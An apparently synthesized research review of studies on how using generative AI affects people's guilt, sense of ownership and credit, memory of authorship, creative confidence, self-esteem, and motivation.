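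In the dissertation *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, Hass (2026) concludes that people feel guilty about using AI to write a message because they see it as dishonest. In the dissertation's experiments, having a friend secretly write the message produced as much guilt as using AI. Buying a card with a printed verse produced none. It takes no more writing than copying from a chatbot, but everyone knows that the sender didn't write the verse. People also felt less guilty if the message was never delivered or if the recipient was only an acquaintance.

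This is good evidence that concealment causes much of the guilt about personal messages, at least the guilt people expect to feel. But greeting cards differ from AI in more than openness, since they are an old custom and choosing one can be a small act of care. A message that openly says AI wrote it would be the most direct test, but Givi and colleagues don't describe one. Such a message might hurt the recipient, and the sender might feel guilty about that instead. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass said that guilt comes when "the recipient expects genuine personal investment". A sender who admits that AI wrote the birthday wishes still hasn't made that investment.

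That expectation is weaker for work messages. If everyone at the analyst's company knows that sales reports start as AI drafts, her name on the cover no longer implies that she wrote every sentence. Like the sender of a greeting card, she would have nothing to confess. But the report might still not feel like hers. Carson and colleagues found large gaps in authenticity and connection but only small amounts of guilt, so removing all the guilt could leave most of those gaps in place. They also don't report whether participants had told anyone about the AI, so we can't tell from their results how much of the guilt came from hiding it.

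Rules determine much of what students have to hide about their AI use. Wonkhe's *Shame and fear won't fix students' AI use* discusses an Australian study whose researchers argue that universities use shame and fear to enforce academic norms. One student said that universities were "looking to catch" people, and another that plagiarism had been "drilled into me even in high school". Clearer permission might relieve students who feel guilty because they fear a teacher's reaction. It wouldn't help the Hong Kong student who felt that AI-written paragraphs taught them nothing, because that complaint would still apply if the teacher had suggested using AI.

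There are some signs that the stigma could fade. In Reif and colleagues' experiments, frequent AI users were less likely to think other users were lazy. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that as AI tools become standard practice, using them reveals less about a person. The experiments by Reif and colleagues and by Schilke and Reimann all appeared by May 2025, when fewer people used AI at work. But Schilke and Reimann found some loss of trust even among people who knew AI well and used it often, and a compulsory disclosure rule did not prevent it. Labelling every document would therefore not be enough to make AI use feel legitimate.

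None of these experiments asked people to make something with AI, randomly assigned some of them to disclose that they had used it, and then measured their guilt. For now, the case that concealment causes guilt is strongest for messages to people the writer is close to, where secrecy produced guilt even without AI. It is weaker for schoolwork, where students also worry about what they have failed to learn, and nearly untested for creative work that people never show anyone.

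## Is the weaker sense of ownership an accurate judgement?

Perhaps people who contribute less to a piece of work should feel less ownership of it. The programming students who used ChatGPT called 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% among those who used Google, but about half of the ChatGPT users had just asked for a solution and accepted it. If the ChatGPT users had also claimed 81%, we would suspect them of overestimating their contribution. On this view, their weaker sense of ownership is accurate and nothing to worry about.

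The objection applies better to some measures of ownership than others. An estimate such as "I wrote 45% of this code" is either roughly true or not, but it is harder to call a feeling of attachment mistaken. For example, the children who thought of a nursery rhyme as theirs because they had heard it first did not believe they had written it.

A weaker sense of ownership can be accurate and still unwelcome. If the analyst used to write her own sales reports and correctly feels that the latest one isn't hers, she may have lost something she valued. Accuracy is a good answer to the charge that chatbots distort people's view of their work, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing.

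### Directing without making

Someone who directs a chatbot could claim the work as their own on the same grounds as a film director or an architect. A director may not act, operate the camera or compose the music, and architects seldom lay bricks, but few people would say that the film or the building isn't theirs.

The comparison with a film director works better the more directing the person does. A film director makes many decisions and can usually explain why a scene turned out as it did. A client who asks an architect for a house with a sea view also sets the goal and approves the result, but isn't considered the architect. The analyst with her one-line prompt seems more like the client. Film credits also name the composer and the camera crew, so directors can call a film their own without claiming everyone else's work.

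In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse who directed the work in 638 public conversations where people worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Users made 75% to 89% of the contributions to setting goals, while the chatbots did nearly all of the work to carry them out. But the chatbots' share of goal-setting grew as the goals became more specific. Chatbots introduced about a third of the detailed requirements in writing tasks and almost half in data analysis.

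The researchers also ran simulations in which AI models played the users. When the simulated users gave vague instructions, the assistant's share of the detailed requirements rose from 31% to 70%. So most people who work with a chatbot set the overall direction, but someone who specifies little leaves many of the details for the chatbot to decide.

### The achievement gap

Philosophers have a more exact way of asking what a person can take credit for. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worried that automated workplaces would produce good results that no worker could claim as an achievement. They proposed four things to consider when judging how great an achievement is:

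- how valuable the result is
- whether the person played a significant part in producing it, and not just by luck
- how much effort, time or attention they committed to it
- whether they acted voluntarily

An achievement doesn't have to meet every one of these criteria. Danaher and Nyholm think an opera by Mozart could be just as great an achievement if it took him less effort than it would have taken a lesser composer. A professional marathon runner may also struggle less on the day than an amateur, but years of training count as commitment too. Making a task harder for no reason doesn't make completing it more praiseworthy.

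The report the analyst got from a one-line prompt does well on value and voluntariness, because it is as useful to the company as if she had written it herself and nobody made her use the chatbot. Her commitment was small, since she spent only a few minutes on it. Her causal role is harder to judge. The report required her prompt, but winning the lottery also requires buying a ticket. Unlike a ticket buyer, she could reasonably expect a good result. Still, a colleague who typed the same line would have got much the same report, so its quality owes very little to her.

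She might instead deserve credit for discovering that a chatbot can handle the quarterly reports. Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement, so she could be proud of that discovery. But it is an achievement in organizing work, and she can make the discovery only once.

Now suppose she spends an afternoon on the report. She rejects the chatbot's explanation for the poor sales in March because she knows that a large customer postponed an order. She also changes what the report leads with and rewrites the conclusion. A colleague who knew less about the business would have produced a worse report. Her causal role is now substantial, and her commitment includes the years she spent learning about the company. This is a real achievement, though it may be a smaller one than writing the whole report alone.

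Danaher and Nyholm call this kind of work "supervisory" collaboration and treat it as the main exception to their argument, but they have a reservation about systems that nobody fully understands. AlphaGo's programmers built and supervised the system, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but its moves surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm don't think the programmers were responsible for the particular moves that won. Similarly, if the chatbot comes up with a clever explanation that the analyst hadn't thought of or asked for, she can take credit for recognizing it but not for having the idea.

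Working with an AI for a long time does not guarantee that a person contributed much. Kim and colleagues imagine two students. One works on an essay with an AI over twenty turns and types every word, but the AI proposed the central thesis. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. The second student has a better claim to the argument, even though the first student's essay looks more like unaided work.

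Other philosophers doubt that the gap is as serious as it sounds. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, shares their concern about achievement at work but argues that the idea of a "gap" depends on several ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes the claim that automation may create such gaps from the stronger claim that people may have fewer chances to achieve things overall. If the analyst uses the afternoon she saved to win back the customer who postponed the order, she could correctly feel less ownership of the report and still achieve more that week.

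### Less credit but the same blame

The analyst's manager might praise her less for a good report if he knew how she produced it. If it contained an invented sales figure, he would probably blame her just as much as if she had made it up herself. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that both reactions can be fair. People have to show some effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to deserve credit, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame. Sending out text without checking it is careless, however little work went into producing it.

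If this is right, people who use AI should feel less like the author of a text but just as responsible for its mistakes. By that standard, the weaker sense of ownership that Rose and colleagues found may have been accurate, but the weaker sense of responsibility that came with it is more worrying.

To find out whether the public agrees with the argument, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore for *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024). Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. In one version, Robin had produced the post by giving a standard chatbot a few short prompts. In another, the AI had learned from Robin's earlier writing. In a third, Robin had written the post without AI, using information from the internet. The post then either helped or harmed many people, and participants rated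 Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Robin used AI. An asterisk marks changes too large to attribute to chance. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the results for the version without AI.

| Change compared with no AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard AI | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* |
| Credit, personalized AI | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
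| Blame, standard AI | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalized AI | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 |

Using a standard chatbot reduced the credit Robin got in all three countries. It did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them, and in the UK it increased it. This is better evidence for the asymmetry than the raw scores. Robin got more blame than credit in every version, even without AI, and the researchers warn that the credit and blame scales may not be comparable.

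Participants gave Robin most of the lost credit back when the AI was personalized, though in China the gain over a standard chatbot could have been due to chance. Robin apparently did no more work on the post than with the standard chatbot, so participants may have been giving credit for the earlier writing that the AI had learned from, much as the professional runner's training counts towards the race. But they were judging a stranger in a short story, and Robin was careless in every version. Somebody who checked the post thoroughly might have earned more credit.

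### Which contributions deserve credit?

People may agree that AI help reduces credit but disagree about how much each kind of help should count. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of one large technology company to imagine writing something for work with a partner. Half imagined working with an AI, and the others imagined working with a colleague. They then chose who should get authorship credit for 18 kinds of contribution.

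The researchers converted the answers into scores from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is), with 0 meaning equal authorship. The table gives the averages for some of the contributions.

| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
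| Turns notes into a cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Writes all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI got more credit for contributing content than for correcting form. It was judged a secondary author when it added ideas, and an equal author when it turned somebody's notes into a cohesive text. Many writers who say that a text is theirs because the ideas are theirs would object to calling the AI an equal author in the second case.

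Participants usually gave the AI less credit than they gave a colleague for the same contribution, although the gaps for new ideas and for turning notes into text could be due to chance. Even when the AI wrote everything, they thought the person deserved an acknowledgement. One explained that "without my drive in the process, the AI would not have written this article." An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked scored 2.48, compared with 1.85 for one that wrote it on request, so participants thought the request itself deserved some credit.

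Some of the participants' reasons fit the analogy with directors, such as who had started the work, who had the final say and who would answer for it. Others said that credit depends on effort, and nobody attributed effort to the AI. But the result is also convenient for people who use AI, since they may get any credit the AI doesn't. The survey presented participants as the ones writing, which may have encouraged them to favour themselves. About a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living.

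These answers make it hard to say what an accurate sense of ownership would be. People could agree that the AI wrote half of the words and still disagree about whether it is half the author. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people judge creative contributions by more than the amount of activity. Better records won't settle the disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to assess the same chat logs from a class assignment. Both graduate students saw similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 and the other kept that student's original mark of 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that such decisions depend on the obligations and norms of the setting, which a record of contributions doesn't contain.

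### Claiming too much

Whatever the right standard for ownership is, people can be wrong about who contributed what. In Zindulka, Goller and colleagues' *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people gave short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each. They copied half of the ideas from a chatbot and thought of the rest themselves, and the chatbot helped them with half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording had come from.

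| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right about half the time. People did worse than that on AI ideas they had put into their own words, so they usually remembered those ideas as their own. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right.

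When the AI had written up a person's own idea, people made the opposite mistake and credited the idea to the AI more than a third of the time. They may have judged whose idea it was by who seemed to have written the sentence, since 58% said they used clues such as tone, grammar and length. This would explain why memory was worst when either the person or the AI had the idea and the other wrote the sentence.

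The experiment made remembering difficult. Each person had 40 ideas on problems that the researchers had chosen, and the memory test showed only the sentences, not the original ideas of a few words each. People would probably remember more about a project they cared about. But the analyst who rewrites the chatbot's explanation for the fall in sales in her own style is doing what led to the most errors in the experiment. She might feel little ownership of the explanation today and sincerely present it as her own next month. In most experiments on ownership, people answer questions within minutes of finishing the work, so the results would not show such a change.

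People can overestimate their contribution even when they judge it soon after the work. Kim and colleagues had ten frequent AI users plan trips with a chatbot and rate their own contributions, then showed them an analysis of the conversation and had them rate themselves again. Their ratings for carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, while their ratings for setting the goals rose by 0.2. One participant said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The result is only suggestive because the study had ten participants, and some may have changed their ratings to match the scores in the analysis.

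People also overestimate how well they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on each one. The participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

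A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The AI users again scored higher, but *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they still overestimated their success by a significant margin.

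Participants had to say how many answers were right, so those who overestimated their scores may have trusted ChatGPT too much without taking credit for the result or thinking any better of themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study with a more direct sign of misjudged ability. Students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later exam without it and didn't notice the decline.

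### When the feeling tracks the contribution

On average, people feel more ownership when they contribute more. For example, people who write the first draft feel more ownership than those who receive one, and they have done more of the work. But this pattern can hold even if many people misjudge their own contribution. A stricter test would compare each person's sense of ownership with a record of what that person did.

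People's sense of ownership is probably most reliable soon after the work, when they can remember which decisions they made. They are likely to claim too much credit when the AI fills in details that nobody discussed, or when they rewrite its ideas and then forget the source. They may claim too little when the AI has polished an idea of theirs until it no longer sounds like them.

People can also be right about one part of the work and wrong about another. The would-be illustrators were proud of picture books they could never have made without AI. They had good reason to feel that the stories and direction were theirs, and would have been mistaken only if they had come to believe they could draw.

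Whether the judgement is accurate matters for the remedies, because some may increase people's sense of ownership more than their contribution. Moving Joshi and Vogel's slider had made people feel more ownership, but Danaher and Nyholm would call that effort arbitrary. Style matching also strengthens people's sense of ownership, but makes it more accurate only if their earlier writing deserves some of the credit. Writing the first draft avoids this problem because it gives people more reason to feel that the work is theirs.

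## Does comparison with a chatbot make people feel inadequate?

Seeing a chatbot's contribution can make people feel worse even when they judge their own correctly. An analyst might know exactly which paragraphs of a sales report are hers and think they are the weakest. Some writers call this kind of self-doubt "AI impostor syndrome", but they use the name for at least two different feelings.

*AI and Imposter Syndrome* (2026), a page from the therapy company Talkspace, describes a worker who feels like a fraud when a manager admires a report that AI largely drafted. Sanchez-Burks (2026), in *Imposter syndrome used to be a lie. AI made it true*, writes about people who can't keep up with the technology, including a teacher who spent most of a summer learning to use AI in her classroom. By October she felt three steps behind because the tools she had mastered were out of date.

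Psychologists use "impostor syndrome" for a lasting sense of inadequacy in people who have shown that they are competent, so the feeling is mistaken by definition. Neither the worker nor the teacher clearly fits. The worker may be right that some of the praise belongs to the AI, and Sanchez-Burks, a behavioural scientist, thinks the teacher is right too. Despite the article's headline, Sanchez-Burks argues that she doesn't have impostor syndrome, and proposes the name "Competence Vertigo" for mastering a skill and then finding that it no longer counts. The article is an opinion piece without data. Percentages of workers who supposedly have AI impostor syndrome circulate online, but several of them have no traceable source.

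### When a machine counts as a rival

Both versions of the claim assume that people measure themselves against AI. In his social comparison theory, published in 1954, the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people often judge their abilities by comparing themselves with others, especially when they have no objective standard. For example, someone who wants to know whether they write well has little to go on except other people's writing. Comparing yourself with someone better (upward comparison) usually lowers your opinion of your own ability, and comparing yourself with someone worse (downward comparison) usually raises it.

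A comparison means little unless the other party is similar enough. Few people feel inadequate because a calculator divides faster than they do. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, argue that generative AI is different because it tells jokes, writes stories and holds conversations, so people see it as "semihuman". People also come across its work without looking for it. The 150 social media users Reich and Teeny surveyed guessed on average that AI had made 29% of the humour and 42% of the visual art they saw on social media.

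Alternatively, people may count the AI's ability as part of their own. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) suggests, drawing on earlier research, that they then compare what they can do using AI to what others can do using it. The analyst would compare herself to a colleague who gets better reports from the same chatbot, and she would feel threatened by a new model only if the colleague used it better than she did. This would also explain why the teacher felt behind even though nobody had asked her to outperform a machine.

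### Seeing work that AI is said to have made

Reich and Teeny provide the largest body of evidence on comparison with AI, and it suggests the opposite of the popular claim that such comparison makes people feel inadequate. They ran 11 experiments with 6,801 people in the US and the UK between June 2024 and February 2025. In each of the seven main experiments, all participants saw the same work, but half believed that AI had made it and half believed that another survey participant had. The works included a poem by Robert Frost and a joke written by AI. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they could do better.

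| Work shown | Confidence if "AI" made it | Confidence if a "person" made it | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Weak or strong caption | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story, second experiment | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 |

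People were more confident in their own ability whenever they thought AI had made the creative work, and they rated its maker as less able. For example, they rated the first story's writer 2.86 out of 7 for storytelling ability on average when they thought it was an AI, and 3.77 when they thought it was a person. Reich and Teeny conclude that people rank AI below other people at creative tasks, so comparing themselves with it is a downward comparison, meaning one with someone or something they consider less able. Believing that AI made the work sometimes made the work itself seem worse too, but this explained less of the difference in confidence than people's opinion of the maker did.

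Most of the support for this explanation comes from statistical mediation, but Reich and Teeny tested it more directly in their last main experiment by randomly assigning people to read either the story or a paragraph of facts about rain. Those who read the facts thought AI and people were about equally good at writing them, and the label made no difference to their confidence.

The extra confidence also affected what people did. After the first story experiment, Reich and Teeny offered participants the chance to write their own story, and 23.5% of those who had read an "AI" story accepted, compared with 14.5% of those who had read a "human" one. In the first caption experiment, everyone wrote a caption. People who had seen the "AI" caption thought theirs was funnier, but three raters who didn't know which group had written each caption found no difference. Confidence without extra skill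 might still help someone who is afraid to start, and Reich and Teeny suggest that students who have to write a personal essay could read AI-written examples instead of other students' work.

These experiments can't show that AI work raises confidence above its normal level, because none of them included a group with no author, AI or human, to compare themselves to. The AI label may have reassured people, or the human label may have discouraged them. The results do show that people are more confident after seeing work they think came from AI than after seeing work they think came from another person like themselves.

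Answers to the main question partly reflect how good people think the work is, since a bad joke is easier to beat than a good one. In two of the extra experiments, people instead rated how confident they were that they could write a short story at all. Those who thought the author was AI were still more confident, but by only 0.45 and 0.33 points, or roughly a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation.

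Each experiment took one to three minutes, and participants had no stake in the work they saw. Reich and Teeny didn't test situations that give people much more reason to feel discouraged, such as spending a morning on a cover letter and then watching a chatbot produce a better one.

### Whether the reassurance will last

If people feel confident because they rank AI low, their confidence should fall when they rank it higher. To test this, Reich and Teeny had 800 people read a short story about falling in love in one of their experiments. All the readers were told whether the author was an AI or a person, and half were also told that the author had scored high on emotional depth. Those told about the author's emotional depth were 0.31 points less confident that they could write a better story.

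In another experiment, 800 people were told they were about to read a story by an AI or a person whose work was high or low in authenticity, but they never read one. Their confidence was 0.76 points lower when the author's work was described as high in authenticity. In both experiments, a flattering description reduced confidence by a similar amount whether the author was an AI or a person, so people don't seem to hold a fixed belief that AI can't be creative. On average, they were still more confident when the author was an AI.

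The quality of the work also matters. In the second caption experiment, 802 people saw either a weak caption ("Back up, cat") or a much funnier one. The funnier caption lowered their confidence by 1.40 points, while the AI label raised it by only 0.42. On these figures, a good caption by an AI leaves people less confident than a bad one by a person. As AI work improves, its quality could easily outweigh any reassurance people get from knowing that an AI made it.

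There is some evidence that the reassurance could last. Among people who read the "AI" poem, those who knew more about AI or saw more of its work were not significantly less confident than the others. But they were all judging the AI of the same period, so the result is weak evidence of how opinions change as the technology improves. Many people also regard creativity as essentially human, and they might keep that view even when AI work is very good.

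None of these experiments involved an AI that participants ranked clearly above other people. For the factual paragraph, they ranked the two about equally, and the difference in confidence disappeared. The theory predicts that the difference would reverse if people ranked AI higher. They may already do so in mathematics, judging by how mathematicians reacted to AI's results in 2026. If the gap grew large enough, people might also stop comparing themselves with AI altogether, as they have with calculators. The reassurance Reich and Teeny measured has probably shrunk wherever people's opinion of AI has risen since early 2025.

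### Losing to a machine

Reich and Teeny's participants looked at somebody else's work without competing against it. Before chatbots became popular, two psychologists ran two experiments in which people believed that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. The first used a test of mental control and the second an intelligence test. People who thought the agent had done better improved afterwards, as long as they didn't feel threatened by the agent or uncomfortable with it.

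So losing to a machine can motivate people. But the experiments measured how well people did next, and doing better doesn't rule out feeling inadequate, because that feeling can make someone try harder. The researchers also controlled who "lost" but not who felt threatened, so the people who felt threatened may have differed from the others in other ways. The intelligence test analysis covered only 76 people.

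In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) asked 797 people to imagine that they had just played in a poker tournament where another player, either a human or an AI, had beaten them or done about as well. The participants then said how willing they would be to work with that player on an unrelated task. They preferred the AI to the human whatever the result, but were less willing to work with an AI that had beaten them than with one that had matched them.

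*Do I want to work with this AI?* (Asbach, 2024), the dissertation that includes this experiment, attributes the drop to lower trust. People doubted the winning AI's goodwill and integrity and, more surprisingly, its competence. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article by one of the researchers published by the German research institute HIIG, explains this by saying that people who feel inferior often experience envy, self-doubt or a threat to their self-esteem. That is plausible, but the results it reports are about trust and willingness to collaborate, so self-doubt is an interpretation rather than a finding of the experiment.

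The lower rating for competence is odd because people who lose to another person often overrate the winner. In research from the 1990s, they rated the winner as more intelligent than neutral observers did, apparently because losing to someone very intelligent is less embarrassing. The poker players may instead have protected themselves by thinking less of the machine. If so, they could trust the AI less without thinking less of themselves. They had also only imagined losing, and at a game they might not care about. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator would find the loss harder to dismiss.

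### Feeling creative while using AI

When people use AI, its work becomes part of their own. *Am I Still Creative?* (Faiella, Zielińska and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 273 people who had used AI tools. Participants rated how creative they felt in general and when using AI. The ratings for using AI were much lower, by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

*Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey that asked people how confident they were in their creativity and how important it was to their identity. People who didn't feel creative in general seldom felt creative with AI. Among those who did, some felt creative with AI and others didn't, and those who trusted AI were more likely to. People with more practice in using AI for creative tasks also felt more creative with it. Many people were still new to the tools when the survey took place in December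 2023, so the gap between feeling creative in general and feeling creative with AI may be smaller now.

This doesn't show that AI makes people doubt their creativity, because the participants didn't rate their general creativity before and after using it. People may feel less creative with AI because it supplies some of the ideas, which is an accurate judgement of that activity. Similarly, somebody can feel less athletic on an electric bicycle without concluding that they are unfit. The survey also didn't ask whether people compared themselves with the AI.

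*Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured creative confidence before and after people used AI. In spring 2024, 36 students from a range of disciplines spent half an hour designing a laboratory building without help, then another half-hour revising the design. For the revision, half used DALL-E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT, and the other half looked for ideas on ArchDaily, a website that shows real buildings.

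After each stage, the students rated how creative they were in general, using statements such as "I have a good imagination", and how creative they had been in the task. The table gives the averages on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Tool for revising | After first design | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General creativity | DALL-E 3 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| General creativity | ArchDaily | 3.54 | 3.74 |
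| Creativity in the task | DALL-E 3 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Creativity in the task | ArchDaily | 3.47 | 3.86 |

Confidence in general creativity fell by about 0.22 points in the AI group and rose by 0.20 in the ArchDaily group. Relative to the ArchDaily group, the AI group's confidence fell by 0.54 standard deviations. Nearly half of that difference comes from the rise among ArchDaily users, based on the averages Xiao and colleagues report, although they attribute it mainly to the fall among AI users. The AI group also happened to start higher, and groups that start high by chance tend to drift back towards the average. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly.

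The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few students, and the data are consistent with a relative fall of anywhere from 0.02 to 1.07 standard deviations. The two groups' confidence in their creativity in the task diverged by almost as much as the estimate (0.48 standard deviations), but this could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that AI damages people's general belief in their creativity without affecting their confidence in the task.

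Xiao and colleagues suggest that working alongside a capable system may have raised the standard by which students judged themselves. The ArchDaily group's results make this less likely. Those students spent half an hour looking at buildings by professional architects, which must have been far better than anything they could draw in that time, and became more confident. Seeing better work is evidently not enough to make people feel inadequate. Perhaps the professionals seemed too far above the students to be rivals, or perhaps adapting a real building left the students more of the creative work.

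Frustration is another possible reason. It rose more among the AI users, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. One student, who was probably not in awe of the image generator, told it, "This picture also has grass on the roof, you failed. Try again." The experiment can't establish the reason, because it had no group that revised without any tool and the researchers didn't ask students whom or what they had compared themselves with.

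### Self-esteem and impostor feelings

Nearly all of these measures concern confidence in a task or in one's creativity. Whether people doubt they could do a task alone after copying AI text is a separate question, though also about confidence. Self-worth is broader than confidence, so the analyst could decide that the chatbot writes better than she does and think no less of herself, especially if she takes more pride in knowing her customers than in her prose. An analyst who has always been the good writer in the office might take it much harder.

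One of the few studies to measure self-esteem appeared in September 2026 in a journal for school students' research. A school student and a university co-author surveyed 121 adults who were current or recent students. They expected frequent AI users to have lower performance self-esteem, the part of self-esteem that rests on competence, but found almost no relationship between AI use and performance self-esteem (a correlation of −0.04).

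This result is only mildly reassuring. A sample of 121 people is too small to rule out a weak relationship, since the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.14. The survey asked only how often people used AI, so someone who checks their spelling with a chatbot every day counts the same as someone who has it write everything. People who felt inadequate beside AI may also have cut back on using it, which would hide any harm to them.

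The same survey found no relationship between AI use and the tendency to compare oneself with people who are doing better. But its questions came from an older scale that covers only comparison with other people, so they couldn't detect comparison with a machine. People who scored higher on that scale had lower performance self-esteem (a correlation of −0.29), as expected from earlier research.

WorkAI, a larger project on AI at work, followed Finnish workers over three survey rounds and found a similar pattern for exhaustion. Workers who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted by work, while frequent AI use alone did not appear to increase exhaustion. Exhaustion isn't a measure of self-worth, but both surveys suggest that the habit of comparing oneself matters more than how often one uses AI.

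Evidence on impostor feelings is thin. In *To ask is human, to answer divine*, Wang and Huang (2025) propose that people who look up to AI as a source of nearly all knowledge may come to feel an almost religious awe towards it. They predict that using AI can help people improve themselves but can also make them anxious that they are impostors living off other people's wisdom. These are predictions for researchers to test, not evidence that awe makes anyone feel like a fraud.

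In a two-wave survey of 478 Chinese university students, those who used AI thoughtfully had weaker impostor feelings about their academic work, while those who used it thoughtlessly had stronger ones. Both groups had capable AI to compare themselves with, so if the quality of its work were enough to make students feel like impostors, both should have felt that way. The result fits better with what Li and colleagues heard from students who felt ashamed and fraudulent after handing in work they couldn't explain.

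It is unclear here too what causes what. Students who already feel like frauds may be more willing to let AI do their work because they don't trust themselves to do it. Both patterns were stronger among students who thought their university's rules on AI were clear. Perhaps clear rules reassure students who use AI in permitted ways and make it harder for the others to believe they are doing nothing wrong.

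## What happens to confidence and enjoyment during and after AI use?

Few people use a chatbot for everything they do. The analyst might have one write her sales report in the morning, then have to write a letter to a customer herself in the afternoon. Using the chatbot may affect how she feels about both the report and the letter.

Researchers study how AI use affects confidence and enjoyment by giving people two tasks in a row. They randomly assign some people to do the first task with AI and others to do it alone, and then everyone does the second task alone. Differences between the groups after the first task show how people feel about work they have just done with AI. Because both groups do the second task the same way, any difference then that chance can't explain has carried over from the first. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used a similar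 design to study whether people keep trying, and found that people solved fewer problems and skipped more after they lost access to AI.

### Motivation and boredom

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*. Participants did office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

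People did better work with ChatGPT. Their performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and their emails were warmer. But the improvement didn't carry over to the second task, which they did without AI. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025), people who had just used AI in some cases did slightly worse on that task than people who hadn't used it at all.

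*Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025), an article about the experiments, reports that when people moved from working with AI to working unaided, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who had worked alone on the first task felt about the same on the second, so the tedium of doing two writing tasks in an online study can't fully explain the change. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because people may have started out much less bored than motivated.

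People's sense of control, by contrast, was lower while they worked with ChatGPT and rose when they went back to working alone. This fits poorly with self-determination theory, in which autonomy supports intrinsic motivation, because these people had more control over the second task and found it less interesting. The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what make it stimulating. That could explain why writing with ChatGPT is dull, but not why people became more bored afterwards, when they did the demanding parts themselves.

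### Contrast or lasting harm?

Writing an email alone might feel tedious just after a chatbot has written one in seconds, much as walking feels slow just after a moving walkway. If this contrast explains Wu and colleagues' results, the boredom should soon fade, and any easy first task, such as tidying up a colleague's draft, should also cause it. If using AI instead makes people less interested in the work itself, the boredom should last.

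The experiments can't settle this because they tracked people from one task to the next, not over the following weeks. The people who worked alone also had a harder first task than the ChatGPT users, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of an easier first task. In their article, the researchers warn that a lack of intrinsic motivation can eventually lead to disengagement and even burnout, but this is a prediction.

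However, contrast with an easier task may not be the whole explanation. Dataconomy reports that people who switched from working alone to working with AI also felt less in control and less motivated. If only ease mattered, they should have welcomed the change. Perhaps working with ChatGPT is less interesting than working alone, and working alone right after using ChatGPT is even less interesting. Dataconomy gives no figures for this group, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

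*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students during a course, which lasts longer than an experiment. Those who had handed their judgement over to AI started to lose motivation during the course, but they kept working and every team delivered a system. Students who were already losing interest may have handed more over.

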